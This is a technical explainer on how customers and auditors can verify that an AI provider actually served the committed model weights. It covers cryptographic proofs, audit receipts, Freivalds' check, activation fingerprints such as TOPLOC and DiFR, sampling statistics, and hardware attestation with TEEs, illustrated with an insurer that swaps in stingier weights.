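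Rounding also has little effect on language models' average performance. Qu and colleagues represent each value in 16 bits and measure perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. GPT-2's perplexity rose from 29.3 to 29.5 on one set of texts and by 0.3 and 0.4 on two others. But even when average performance is similar, the rounded model can write a different answer from the original, just as tiny numerical differences changed the text in Thinking Machines' Feynman experiment.

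A provider can close the gap by serving the fixed-point model. The proof then applies exactly to the answer the customer received. But the auditor has to test that version, and the commitment has to contain its rounded weights. South and colleagues instead let the provider prove that the committed model can produce the answer within certain accuracy bounds, since rounding may change outputs by a few percent. This works better for numerical scores than for text, and wider bounds make it easier for a dishonest provider to use other weights.

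Researchers are also trying to make the proof more precise. *OpenLLM* (Yang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) builds proofs from reusable parts, one for each type of operation, and reports better numerical accuracy than earlier systems. *Zero-Knowledge AI Inference with High Precision* (Riasi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) works with IEEE 754, the standard for floating-point numbers. Attestable reports proving the non-linear operations in floating point but still converts the matrix multiplications, which make up most of a language model's computation, to 8-bit integers. Even an exact floating-point proof would have to specify the order of every addition, and the server would have to follow that order regardless of load.

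### Two servers and open weights

If the weights are public, the provider doesn't need to hide them, and the customer may care more about keeping her questions private. *Private and Verifiable Outsourcing of Open-Weight LLM Inference* (Gupta, Katz and Miers, 2026) proposes a protocol for this case that uses two servers. Neither server learns what she asked, and she can check the answer against data that the model's owner publishes alongside the weights. That data serves as a commitment, so she has to get it from someone she trusts.

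With this protocol, a customer can use Llama 2-70B while storing 179 MB on her device, compared with 140 GB for the full model. Gupta and colleagues report that the protocol runs about 11 to 14 times faster than SIGMA, an earlier system that keeps questions private but does not verify answers. Each server does no more work than ordinary inference requires, but the customer presumably has to pay for two servers instead of one.

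The protocol works even if both servers are dishonest, as long as they don't collude. She would therefore want to choose two companies with no reason to collude, though she cannot confirm cryptographically that they haven't. The insurer's customer could not use the protocol unless the insurer published its weights.

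## Receipts that the provider must open when challenged

If proving every answer is impractical, a provider can instead promise to justify any answer on request. It runs the model as usual and keeps the run's internal values, known as the trace. It returns each answer with a receipt, a short commitment to the trace. Most receipts are never opened, but if a verifier challenges an answer, the provider must reveal whichever parts of the trace the verifier picks. The verifier then checks that these parts match the receipt and follow from the committed weights.

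*Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces this approach back to 1999, when researchers used random checks to find out whether remote computers had skipped their tasks or made up the results.

### Why the receipt comes first

The audited weights produce a five-step trace for our customer's claim: three products (0 for the missing police report, 98 and 99), their total of 197, and the decision to pay. Suppose the insurer secretly uses 90 as the third weight, gets 188 and denies the claim. An auditor who knows the audited weights then checks one of the steps.

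Without a receipt, the insurer can tailor its reply so that the error is always in a step the auditor didn't ask about. If the auditor asks for the third product, the insurer correctly says 99. If the auditor asks about the total, the insurer correctly says that 0, 98 and 90 make 188.

With a receipt, the insurer has to commit to all five values when it sends the denial. At least one step must be wrong, because five correct steps would have led to a payment. An auditor who checks one step at random will find an error at least one time in five, and checking every step will always find one.

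The provider must not be able to predict which step the verifier will pick, so Jin and colleagues have the verifier keep its selection secret until the provider has submitted its commitments. They also warn that a provider can learn from earlier audits which parts a verifier tends to check, so the verifier should keep changing its strategy or choose uniformly at random. Baser and colleagues follow the same order. *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (2026) does too, with the provider committing to a fingerprint of its activations at each token before the verifier picks the tokens to open.

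### CommitLLM in four steps

LambdaClass' *CommitLLM* is a prototype of this design for models with public weights. The Center for Cryptography and Distributed Systems (2026) at the University of Buenos Aires, which developed it with the software company, announced it in April 2026. It has four steps:

1. **Setup.** The verifier downloads the public weights and computes a key from them. The key contains a Merkle root over the weights, the model's configuration, and some secret vectors for checking matrix multiplications.
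2. **Commit.** The provider runs the model on its GPUs and returns a receipt. The receipt fixes the trace, the prompt, the random numbers used to select tokens, the token count and the deployment manifest, which lists the software and settings around the weights.
3. **Audit.** The verifier names some token positions and layers, and the provider opens those parts of the trace.
4. **Verify.** The verifier checks the openings on an ordinary processor, without a GPU.

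In the last step, the verifier follows a token through the model. It uses a Merkle proof to check that the numbers that first represent the token come from the committed weights. It checks the large matrix multiplications with the secret vectors and recomputes the simpler operations between them. Finally, it repeats the choice of the next token, using the random numbers fixed in the receipt. The check fails if the model uses an operation that the verifier's software does not support.

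### Freivalds' check

Most of the arithmetic in a language model is multiplying a weight matrix W by a list of numbers x to get a new list y. A verifier who repeated all of these multiplications would do as much work as the provider, but Freivalds' check, from 1977, avoids this.

During setup, the verifier picks a secret random list r and computes v = rW. Later, when the provider claims that y = Wx, the verifier tests whether

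v · x = r · y

If the claim is true, both sides equal rWx. Take a matrix W with the rows (2, 1) and (1, 3), and let x = (4, 5). The correct result is

y = (2×4 + 1×5, 1×4 + 3×5) = (13, 19)

If the verifier's secret is r = (3, 5), then

v = (3×2 + 5×1, 3×1 + 5×3) = (11, 18)

v · x = 11×4 + 18×5 = 134

r · y = 3×13 + 5×19 = 134

If the provider claims (13, 20) instead, the right side becomes 139 and the verifier rejects the claim. But a provider that knew r could claim (18, 16), which gives 3×18 + 5×16 = 134 and passes. The verifier therefore has to keep r secret for as long as it uses the key.

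If the verifier works in a field with p elements and picks each entry of r uniformly at random, it misses a false claim with probability 1/p. Let d be the difference between the claimed y and the correct one. A false claim passes only if r · d = 0. At least one entry of d is nonzero, and whatever the other entries of r are, exactly one of the p possible values for the matching entry of r makes the sum zero. The probability of missing the error is about 1% for p = 101 and about one in 4 billion for a 32-bit prime. The provider has no information about r, so more computing power doesn't help it.

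For an 8192 by 8192 matrix, the provider performs about 67 million multiplications and the verifier only 16,384. The verifier must read all the weights once to compute v for each matrix, but can then delete them. For Llama 70B, the vectors contain roughly 6 million numbers, compared with 70 billion weights.

The test requires exact arithmetic because any rounding difference would make the two sides unequal. The models tested with CommitLLM store both weights and activations as 8-bit integers, and adding integers gives the same result in any order.

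### Attention and the cost of the prototype

The exception is attention, the operation in which a model draws on earlier tokens. GPUs compute it in 16-bit floating point and do not reproduce it bit for bit, so the verifier recomputes it and accepts small differences. In LambdaClass's tests of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on more than 1,000 tokens of text, over 99.8% of the recomputed values were within one step of the provider's on the 256-step 8-bit scale. The largest mismatches were 8 steps for Qwen and 9 for Llama. A dishonest provider could alter values by at least that much unnoticed, and the tests don't establish whether this is enough to change an answer.

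Attention also depends on values that the model stored for every earlier token. A deep audit opens all of these values, but a routine audit checks only a sample, so it might miss a provider that tampered with a few of them.

According to the Center for Cryptography and Distributed Systems, recording the trace slows the provider down by 12 to 14%. That figure excludes computing the commitment, which takes even longer. The prototype does this while the provider waits, although LambdaClass thinks a production system could postpone it. Checking a token from Llama 70B takes about 1.3 milliseconds in a routine audit of 10 layers and about 10 milliseconds in a full audit of all 80. If a provider altered only one layer and the verifier picked its 10 at random, a routine audit would miss the change seven times out of eight.

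### Following one path through the network

Anchuri and colleagues check much less of each run. In a simple neural network, each value in a layer is a weighted sum of values from the previous layer, passed through a fixed function φ:

a_j = φ(Σ_i w_ij a_i)

The provider commits to all these values. The verifier picks one value in the output layer at random, and the provider opens it, along with the values that feed into it and the weights that connect them. The verifier checks the equation, then picks one of the feeding values at random and repeats the process, layer by layer, until it reaches the input.

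Anchuri and colleagues found that two models tend to differ mainly in their later layers. A path always crosses those layers, and it ends at an input that the provider cannot change. Checking isolated values would be simpler, but a check in an early layer would usually pass even for a different model.

On Llama-2-7B, the provider took 5.8 milliseconds to commit to the trace, and the verifier took 12.44 milliseconds to check a path. zkLLM, a zero-knowledge system that Anchuri and colleagues ran on the same machine, took 388.3 seconds to produce a proof and 2.36 seconds to check it. But zkLLM's proof was smaller, at 183 KB against about 3.4 MB for the path test, because the path test also requires the provider to send the weights on the path.

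To test whether a path would reveal a substituted model, the researchers first trained two copies of the image classifier ResNet-18, one to distinguish dogs from cats and the other to distinguish dogs from squirrels. They ran both on the same 3,522 pictures of dogs and followed 50 random paths for each picture. At each layer they measured how far the second model's values were from those the first model would produce, so an honest run would score zero. The average over a path never fell below 0.070.

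They also compared the base version of Llama-2-7B with its chat version on 25 short texts. The average difference rose from about 0.013 in the first of the 32 blocks of layers to 0.267 in the last. An 8-bit copy of the same model would probably differ less than that from the original, and the verifier would then have to distinguish the difference from ordinary rounding errors.

A more determined provider could run a cheaper model and then invent a trace to fit the real weights. A test of this attack on Llama-2-7B used gradient descent to adjust the false values step by step and reduce the mismatch. The mismatch never dropped below 0.373 over about 3.5 million paths, though better attacks may exist.

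The guarantee is also weaker than that of a zero-knowledge proof. Anchuri and colleagues have good evidence that the test catches a provider that runs a substantially different model and commits to its actual trace. If a provider instead alters a single value in a layer of 4,096, one path has at most a 1 in 4,096 chance of catching it. The verifier can follow more paths, which makes the proofs larger, but the researchers leave protection against arbitrary cheating in language models as an open problem.

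### How many answers to audit

Low odds on one answer may be acceptable if the verifier audits many. Suppose a provider substitutes a share f of its answers, and a verifier audits k answers at random with a check that always recognises a substitute. The chance that all k are genuine is (1 − f)^k, so the chance of finding at least one substitute is

1 − (1 − f)^k

If the provider substitutes 5% of its answers and the verifier audits 60, this is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%.

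| Share of answers substituted | Audits needed for a 95% chance of detection |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The number of audits hardly depends on the size of the service, so 59 is enough even for a provider with a billion answers. If each audit detects a substitute only with probability d, f × d replaces f in the formula. In an example from *IMMACULATE*, a provider cheats on 10% of requests and the check catches only 1% of the cheating, so about 3,000 audits are needed. The path test would need about 245,000 audits to catch a provider that alters one value in 4,096 in 5% of its answers.

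Random audits are good at finding habitual cheating but give little protection to a single customer. If the insurer uses the stingy weights for only one of 10,000 claims, 60 audits have a 0.6% chance of finding it.

Anchuri and colleagues argue that even a small risk of being caught can deter a provider if the penalty is severe. On average, cheating loses money if the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty exceeds the gain. Suppose a verifier audits one answer in 1,000 and always recognises a substitute. A provider that saves one cent per answer by using a cheaper model would be deterred by any penalty above $10. Deterring an insurer that saves $10,000 by wrongly denying a claim would take a penalty of more than $10 million. The argument is therefore much more convincing for cheap chatbot answers than for insurance decisions, and in both cases someone must be able to impose the penalty.

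### Who can challenge, and for how long

The right to challenge her own answer would serve the insurer's customer best. A full audit of her claim would settle her question even if the insurer rarely cheats. But if audits are free for every customer, a few could overwhelm the provider with challenges, so a provider might reasonably charge a fee and refund it when the answer fails the audit.

*IMMACULATE* relies on a trusted auditor to make challenges. The auditor poses as an ordinary user and asks for a proof only after receiving the answer. This works as long as the provider cannot tell the auditor's requests from everyone else's. An auditor could avoid the need for disguise by collecting receipts from real customers, with their permission, and challenging a random selection, because the provider would have answered all the requests before anyone chose which ones to audit.

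The rules also have to treat a missing trace as a failed audit. Otherwise a provider could cheat on some answers and claim to have lost their traces. The customer needs a receipt signed by the provider, so that the provider cannot later deny having issued it.

LambdaClass lists the memory needed to keep traces during the audit period among CommitLLM's main overheads. Jin and colleagues' system stores between 1 and 5 MB per request, and long texts would presumably need more. Without that increase, a chatbot service with a million requests a day would accumulate 90 to 450 TB in 90 days. An insurer that decides 1,000 claims a day would need less than 2 TB for a year, so it could keep traces until the deadline for appeals has passed.

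A provider that stores only the requests to save space has to run them again when challenged. The new run matches the receipt only if it reproduces every bit of the old trace, which ordinary servers don't guarantee.

### Auditing weights that stay secret

CommitLLM is of little use to a provider that keeps its weights secret. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) points out that an auditor cannot run Freivalds' check with only a commitment, because computing v = rW requires the weights. The openings also reveal information about the weights, because each pair of x and Wx gives equations that W must satisfy. Sixteen fully opened answers of 512 tokens each could be enough to solve for a matrix with 8,192 columns.

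An auditor who had the weights in March could compute v, return the weights, and still run Freivalds' check in June. The customer would have to rely on the auditor because the provider could not safely show her the openings.

Jin and colleagues' protocol, AFTUNE, moves the check to a trusted execution environment (TEE) on the provider's side. The provider publishes a hash of the model in advance. When it answers a request, it records the activations at the boundaries between blocks of layers and sends their hashes to the client. The client can later pick a block to check. The TEE loads that block's weights and recorded activations, checks them against the hashes and recomputes the block. It then reports whether the results agree, without the weights leaving the TEE.

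Dividing the model into blocks matters because the TEE in their experiments had only 16 GB of memory, far too little for a 140 GB model. Larger blocks have fewer boundaries to record but take longer to check:

| Model | Layers per block | Slowdown | Storage per request | Verification time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1 | 14% | 3.75 MB | 6.3 s |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 | 4% | 0.84 MB | 12.5 s |
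| Qwen3-14B | 1 | 15% | 3.16 MB | 17.5 s |
| Qwen3-14B | 4 | 7% | 0.88 MB | 27.0 s |

Checking any one block should reveal that the provider has replaced the whole model, but a single random check has only a one in eight chance of catching a change to one of the eight four-layer blocks in Llama-3.1-8B. If the provider uses the altered model for 5% of answers, a 95% chance of detection requires 478 audits, compared with 59 if it replaces the whole model for those answers. AFTUNE can also check fine-tuning, so a provider could show that a customised model came from the committed one through the agreed training. This takes more time and storage, adding 17% to the training time for Qwen3-14B in one configuration and requiring 206 GB for 2,048 training examples.

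*IMMACULATE* also keeps the weights secret, but without a TEE. For each audited answer, the provider proves how far its scores for possible next tokens were from those of the committed full-precision model, and the auditor examines these distances over many answers. Recording the scores reduces the server's throughput by about 1%. The method can also expose a provider that bills for hidden reasoning tokens it never generated, which no test of the visible text could do. It assumes that the provider cheats to save money and does so on at least 10% of requests, so it is not designed for an insurer that singles out a few claims.

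AFTUNE, like CommitLLM, has to tolerate small numerical differences. To test whether a provider could exploit this tolerance, Jin and colleagues searched for the smallest changes to the recorded activations that would alter the model's prediction. With bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, many of these changes were about as small as ordinary rounding errors, so no threshold could reliably separate the two. With 32-bit numbers, the rounding errors were 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller and the manipulation stood out. Jin and colleagues therefore treat 32 bits as the minimum for checking answers, which would increase the memory for a 70-billion-weight model from 140 to 280 GB.

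The paper adds that the attack would be difficult in practice even at 16 bits, because the provider must solve an optimisation problem before the user notices a delay. That is reassuring for a chatbot, but an insurer that takes three weeks to decide a claim has plenty of time to solve it.

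## Activation fingerprints checked by re-running the model

A verifier who has the weights and a GPU can check an answer by running the model again. This takes far more computation than Freivalds' check, but it works on ordinary floating-point servers, where Freivalds' exact test fails. The provider sends each answer with an activation fingerprint, a compact record of some of the model's activations. The verifier runs the same text through its own copy of the model and checks that the resulting activations are close enough to the recorded ones.

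### Why an ordinary hash fails

Suppose the three largest activations for a piece of text are 40, 72 and 55 on the provider's GPU but 41, 72 and 54 on the verifier's. The weights are identical and the differences come from rounding, yet SHA-256 would turn the two lists into unrelated strings. Rounding the values to the nearest ten before hashing doesn't help, because 55 becomes 60 and 54 becomes 50. Coarser rounding makes such cases rarer, but the hash still changes if a single value crosses a boundary.

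Differences like these are common. In a test for *Seal, Then Sample*, 4 of 20 repeat runs of a fixed model on the same input produced different tokens from the first run. Different hardware adds to the variation. *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of Nvidia's A100 and H100 GPUs, which compute slightly different logits, the scores a model assigns to the possible next tokens. These differences are regular enough that the researchers could identify the serving software and GPU type from prompts and answers alone.

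*EigenAI* (2026) describes a service that removes the noise, so every honest re-run matches bit for bit and an ordinary hash is enough. But *DiFR*, a November 2025 paper by Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, points out that exact comparison requires the verifier to use the same software and kind of GPU as the provider. Providers use many combinations of the two, so the researchers expect verifiers will still need to tolerate some variation.

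Unlike SHA-256, a locality-sensitive hash is designed to give similar inputs similar hashes, so a verifier can compare two hashes to measure how far apart their inputs were.

### TOPLOC step by step

TOPLOC (2025) applies this idea to language models. According to *VeriLLM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), the provider records the 128 largest activations in the model's final layer for every 32 tokens, which takes 258 bytes. In Llama-3.1-8B, the final layer has 4,096 activations per token at 2 bytes each, so storing all of them for 32 tokens would take 262,144 bytes, about 1,000 times as much.

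The check has four steps:

1. The provider finds the 128 largest activations and notes their positions.
2. It computes a polynomial, modulo a prime, whose value at each of those positions is the activation found there.
3. It sends the polynomial's coefficients with the answer.
4. The verifier re-runs the text, finds its own 128 largest activations, and compares each one with the polynomial's value at the same position.

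In the example above, let the provider's three largest activations, 40, 72 and 55, be at positions 1, 3 and 4. With p = 101, the polynomial through these points is

P(x) = 90x² + 60x + 92

At position 1, for example, 90 + 60 + 92 = 242, which leaves a remainder of 40 when divided by 101. The provider sends only the coefficients 90, 60 and 92. The verifier finds 41, 72 and 54 at the same positions and computes P(1) = 40, P(3) = 72 and P(4) = 55 from the coefficients. The differences are 1, 0 and 1, so the answer passes if the verifier tolerates differences of up to 2.

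Suppose the provider had advertised a different model, whose largest activations in the verifier's re-run are 61, 50 and 66 at positions 0, 3 and 5. The polynomial gives 92, 72 and 16 at those positions. The differences are 31, 22 and 50, so the answer fails the check.

The polynomial saves space because the provider doesn't have to send the positions. In the real scheme, 128 coefficients take up 256 of the 258 bytes, and the other two hold a number used to shorten the positions. An honest verifier's list may include a few positions that narrowly missed the provider's list. The polynomial gives meaningless values there, so TOPLOC has to tolerate some complete mismatches as well as small differences.

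The fingerprint reveals some of the model's internal values to the verifier. Baser and colleagues consider this a violation of the user's privacy, because those values depend on what the user wrote.

### Checking a whole answer in one pass

A model writes an answer one token at a time because each token depends on the ones before it. The verifier already has the finished text, so it can process all the tokens in parallel. According to *DiFR*, parallel processing often handles three to five times as many tokens per second, so a check would take roughly 20 to 33% of the computing time needed to write the answer.

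Wang and colleagues give a much lower figure of about 1%. But their formula divides the length of the prompt by the combined length of the prompt and the answer, so it gives 1% only when the prompt makes up 1% of the text. For a long insurance file and a one-word decision, it would give close to 100%. The formula also leaves out the work of processing the answer's tokens, which the verifier has to do too. The higher estimate is a safer guide, and it is still low enough for spot checks, since re-running one answer in 100 would add about 0.3% or less to the total computation.

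### SVIP and the provider that runs two models

*SVIP* (2024) is an earlier scheme that doesn't require the verifier to re-run the large model. The verifier holds a secret 48-bit string. The provider feeds the model's hidden states (activations) and an encoded form of the secret into a small extra network, then returns the output. The verifier uses the text and the secret to compute 128 numbers and checks whether the provider's output predicts them. The extra network is trained so that its output predicts them well only when the hidden states come from the advertised model.

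The main tests covered five advertised models with 13 to 70 billion weights and six substitutes with at most 7 billion. This large difference in size makes the test fairly easy. A quantized copy of the advertised model would be harder to detect because its hidden states would be much more similar.

In 2026 Ziyang Liu, an independent researcher, objected in *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* that a provider could serve customers from a cheaper model and run the advertised one only when a verifier asked for a check. The hidden states would be genuine, but the customer's answer would have come from the cheaper model. This objection applies only if the provider can handle checks separately from customer requests. If it had to return the secret-task result with every answer, it would have to run the advertised model every time.

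Liu solves this by having the provider commit to a fingerprint before any check. The fingerprint comes from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks a layer's activations into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once. For each token, the provider keeps the 32 strongest features. It puts them in a Merkle tree, along with hashes of the request and the answer, and returns the root. The verifier then picks random tokens, and the provider opens their features. The score is the features' average distance from reference values, measured in units of the ordinary variation between honest runs.

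Liu tested the protocol on three models with 1.7, 2 and 9 billion weights. For the smallest, Liu set the threshold at 1.509, the highest score among 112 honest runs. All 17 attacks exceeded the threshold for the model they imitated. The attack that came closest scored 4.19 and used a smaller model fine-tuned to imitate the features of the 1.7-billion-weight model. An attacker that invented that model's features without running it could not get below 44.24. Committing to the features added 18.5% to the running time for single requests but at most 2.1% for batches of 32.

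Liu also reports that a version of SVIP missed all 11 attacks in a direct comparison. The set-up largely explains this result, because the provider always used the genuine model for SVIP's check.

No other group appears to have repeated the results. Liu also did not test anything close to the case that motivates the paper, in which a provider sells a 7-billion-weight model as one with 70 billion. The reference values come from 96 published prompts, so a provider might recognise those prompts and run the advertised model only for them. Liu leaves the use of secret, changing prompts to future work.

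The commitment also doesn't show that the committed model wrote the answer. A provider can generate the answer with a substitute model, run the advertised model as well, and commit to the advertised model's features. In Liu's measurements, this took 97% as long as honest service, so a provider would save almost no money by doing it. But the insurer could pay for the extra run on every claim and still profit from a single wrongful denial.

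### Comparing tokens under a shared seed

*DiFR* describes two methods. One, Token-DiFR, checks the choice of tokens as well as the model's calculation. Many serving programs choose a token by adding a random number to each logit and taking the highest total. A shared seed gives the provider and the verifier the same random numbers.

Suppose our insurer uses a language model to write its decisions, and the next word could be "approve", "deny" or "refer":

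| Word | Logit | Random number | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| approve | 5.0 | 0.1 | 5.1 |
| deny | 4.6 | 0.3 | 4.9 |
| refer | 2.0 | 0.9 | 2.9 |

The verifier expects "approve". If the provider returned that word, the score for this token is zero. If it returned "deny", the score is the gap between the totals for "approve" and "deny", 5.1 − 4.9 = 0.2. If it returned "refer", the score is 2.2. The verifier caps very large gaps and averages the scores over many tokens. The provider only has to send the answer.

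The other method, Activation-DiFR, compares activations. The provider and the verifier use a shared seed to generate the same random matrix, which compresses thousands of activations into a fingerprint of a handful of numbers. The provider sends its fingerprint, and the verifier measures how far that fingerprint is from its own. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma guarantees that this kind of random compression roughly preserves distances, so similar activations have similar fingerprints.

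The researchers tested both methods on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, with about a million tokens for each configuration. The honest runs used A100 and H200 GPUs, singly or in groups of four. The alterations included converting the weights to 4 bits and storing the KV cache (the values kept for earlier tokens) in 8 bits. The table gives the results for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models to check. The scores count only performance with false alarms below 1%. A score of 0.5 means guessing, and 1 means perfect separation of honest from altered runs.

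| Method | Tokens checked | 4-bit weights | 8-bit cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token-DiFR | 300 | 0.977 | 0.587 |
| Token-DiFR | 1,000 | 1.000 | 0.718 |
| Token-DiFR | 10,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Activation-DiFR | 2 | 0.985 | 0.571 |
| Activation-DiFR | 4 | 1.000 | 0.700 |
| Activation-DiFR | 16 | 1.000 | 0.998 |

Token-DiFR needs more text than checks on activations do because a quantized model usually chooses the same token as the original, often more than 95% of the time, and a matching token provides no evidence of quantization. Activations differ slightly even when the tokens match. Still, Token-DiFR can detect 8-bit weights within a few thousand tokens, which tests that use only output text could hardly do.

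Token-DiFR can also catch faults that activation fingerprints miss. The bug that made Anthropic's servers drop the most probable token occurred after the model computed its activations, so a fingerprint of the final layer would have looked normal. The researchers simulated a similar fault by choosing 1% of tokens at random from the most likely candidates. Averaging the gaps did not expose the mildest version in Qwen3-30B-A3B, but a score that counted only the largest gaps separated it perfectly from normal output with 10,000 tokens.

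### Setting the threshold

A verifier sets the threshold by collecting scores from runs it knows to be honest. A lower threshold catches smaller substitutions but causes more false alarms. At a false alarm rate of 1%, a verifier that checks 1,000 batches of answers a month from an honest provider will wrongly flag about 10 of them. Retesting a flagged batch helps if the alarm was due to chance, but not if it was due to a steady difference in hardware, which will show up again in the second test.

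Confirming that a false alarm rate is low requires many honest runs. Liu used 112 and set the threshold at their highest score, so none of them could exceed it. The true rate could still be as high as 2.6%, the upper limit of the paper's 95% confidence range. At that rate, a service that checked a million answers a day would raise 26,000 false alarms.

Verifiers also have to decide which runs count as honest. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the same weights had an average Token-DiFR score of 0.06 when run in HuggingFace's software instead of vLLM. The 4-bit quantized copy scored 0.05 in vLLM. A threshold on the average that accepted the honest HuggingFace server would have accepted the quantized copy too. The researchers left the HuggingFace runs out of their main results for this model and said that users must decide whether such differences are acceptable. Changing the software made almost no difference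 for the other two models.

It helps to match the provider's hardware. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the researchers measured how many bytes per token a fingerprint needed to detect the 8-bit cache with a score of 0.999:

| | Activation-DiFR | TOPLOC |
|---|---|---|
| Provider and verifier both on H200 | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| Provider on A100, verifier on H200 | 7.25 | 32 |

TOPLOC normally sends about 8 bytes per token, so in the second case it would need four times its usual amount of data.

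*DiFR* criticises TOPLOC's single threshold for all models as too coarse to detect quantization. When the researchers fitted a threshold to each model, they could use TOPLOC's fingerprints to detect 4-bit copies of the models after relatively few tokens. The weakness therefore seems to be mostly in the threshold, and a verifier could fix it without changing what the provider sends.

### A provider that adapts

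A detector that catches every alteration in a test may still fail against a provider that knows how the detector works. One simple detector averages how unlikely each token is under the verifier's model. A quantized model tends to choose slightly less likely tokens, but the provider can offset this by lowering the temperature, the setting that controls randomness. In the *DiFR* tests, this made the simple detector little better than guessing. Token-DiFR still worked because the provider has to match particular tokens, not just an average.

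Activation fingerprints show that the advertised model would produce these activations when it reads the text, but they don't show that the model wrote it. An insurer could have a person write a claim denial, run it through the audited model, and send a fingerprint that passes the check.

A provider could perhaps save well over half the cost by writing answers with a very cheap model and then running the advertised model over them in one pass. *DiFR* argues that this would save nothing because the provider would still have to run the correct model, but the paper itself estimates that reading a finished text is three to five times faster than writing one. Liu's estimate of 97% suggests the saving would be smaller, but it comes from a single server set-up and, as Liu acknowledges, ignores savings from parallel hardware.

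Token-DiFR largely solves this problem if the provider cannot choose the seed, because a denial written by a person would contain many tokens that the audited model would not have chosen. But the method evaluates many tokens together, and a single altered word can look like the differences that occur in honest runs. When an A100 server ran Qwen3-30B-A3B honestly, about one token in 100 had a gap above 0.61. The gap of 0.2 between "approve" and "deny" would therefore not prove that the word had been changed, even though that word decides the claim.

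### Who can run the check

TOPLOC and both DiFR methods require the verifier to have the weights, so outsiders can use them only on open models. *DiFR* reports a November 2025 test that sent 2,000 prompts to each of five public services offering Llama 3.1 8B. Setting the temperature to zero removed the random choice of tokens, so the test didn't need a shared seed. Groq's answers were close to those of the full 16-bit model, and Silicon Flow's resembled those of an 8-bit version, which the company advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more. The last two used an older chat template and system prompt, which probably explains much of the difference. A dishonest provider could pass this test by running the right model only when the temperature is zero.

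Customers of a closed model would have to rely on someone who has the weights. Wang and colleagues criticise TOPLOC for depending on a trusted party to re-run the model, and propose using a randomly chosen group of verifiers instead. Each verifier commits to its results before seeing the others', so it can't copy them, and a new group can settle disputes. This requires most verifiers in the whole network to be honest. It also gives every verifier the weights, which the insurer would never accept.

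The insurer's customer would therefore need the auditor to re-run the model on her claim, using a copy of the weights that the auditor has checked against the commitment.

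## Hardware attestation that a server loaded the committed weights

In a server with a trusted execution environment (TEE), the processor supplies evidence about the server, so nobody outside needs a copy of the weights. The processor keeps even the server's operating system and administrators out of the TEE. Early versions such as Intel's SGX protected a single program and had too little memory for most AI models. Newer ones, such as Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, protect a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with keys that the operator never receives.

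The insurer's customer can't see what is inside the TEE, so isolation alone wouldn't help her. Remote attestation gives her a signed report of the software that started there.

### From start-up to the first prompt

Suppose the insurer lets her submit her claim through an app to a model running in a TEE. The app should send nothing until it has checked the server. Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues (2026), in *ENCLAVEX*, describe how attestation works with TDX, and Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, include a fresh encryption key in the report. Put together, the steps are:

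1. The processor starts the virtual machine and hashes its firmware. The firmware then hashes the operating system and its start-up settings.
2. The virtual machine generates a new pair of encryption keys and keeps the private one to itself.
3. The app sends a random number. The virtual machine requests a report containing the hashes, its public key and the random number.
4. A separate protected program on the same machine signs the report with a key that Intel has certified.
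5. The app checks the signature and Intel's certificates, and compares the hashes with the values it expects.
6. If everything matches, the app encrypts the claim with the public key and sends it.

The random number prevents the insurer from replaying an old report. The public key ties the report to the machine that will read the claim. Without the key, the insurer could get a report from a server with the right software and send the claim to a different server.

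The hashes usually accumulate in a register, a small storage slot that starts at zero. For each component,

new value = H(old value ‖ H(component))

Software can add to the register but cannot return it to an earlier value, so the final value commits to every component and the order in which they loaded.

Language models run mostly on the GPU, which needs its own report. According to Schambach and colleagues, the virtual machine sends the GPU a random number, and the GPU returns its measurements with a signature. The GPU creates the signing key at start-up and certifies it with an identity key built into the chip. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* explains that the factory fuses a private key into each GPU, where no software can read it. The verifier follows the certificates back to NVIDIA and checks with an NVIDIA service that none has been revoked. The verifier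 then downloads NVIDIA's reference values for that version of the driver and firmware and compares them with the measurements.

The operator could still tap the connection between the processor and the GPU, so the two chips agree on a secret key and encrypt everything that passes between them.

Schambach and colleagues timed 100 attestations of a TDX virtual machine with an H200 GPU and measured an average of 1.16 seconds. The verifier ran on the same machine, so this figure excludes network delays. The researchers also had to skip part of Intel's signature check because their processor was a pre-production model. A provider usually needs the full procedure only when a server starts or a new client connects, and it doesn't slow down individual answers.

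### Modelwrap and weights that load later

The report covers the software at launch, but the server reads the weights from disk afterwards. The insurer could start the software that the app expects and then give it a disk with the weights 97, 98, 90, and the report would be the same.

One solution is to put the weights into the virtual machine's image, so the launch measurement includes them. Tinfoil considered this but wanted to use one image for many models. Its system, Modelwrap, instead puts a commitment to the weights into the measured part, along with software that enforces it.

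Tinfoil computes a Merkle root over the disk image that holds the weights and adds the root to the kernel command line, a line of settings that Linux receives when it starts. The launch measurement covers this line, so the signed report depends on the root. Linux checks the weights against the root using dm-verity, which Android phones have used since 2013 to detect tampering with their system files. Whenever a program reads a block of the weight file, dm-verity hashes the block and follows the tree up to the root. If the result doesn't match, the program gets an error instead of the data.

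Suppose the server's command line contains the root that the auditor signed. If the insurer attaches a disk with the stingy weights, the server fails to load them because they don't match the root. If the insurer also changes the root to match the new disk, the server loads the stingy weights, but the launch measurement changes and the customer's app does not send her claim.

Tinfoil says it can use vLLM without modification because the operating system does the checking. On a fast solid-state drive, loading a model that isn't already in memory takes about 80% longer with the checks. Once the weights are in GPU memory, dm-verity no longer checks anything, and the model runs at full speed. Tinfoil expects a newer version of Linux to speed up these first reads by roughly 35%. All these figures come from Tinfoil, which sells the service.

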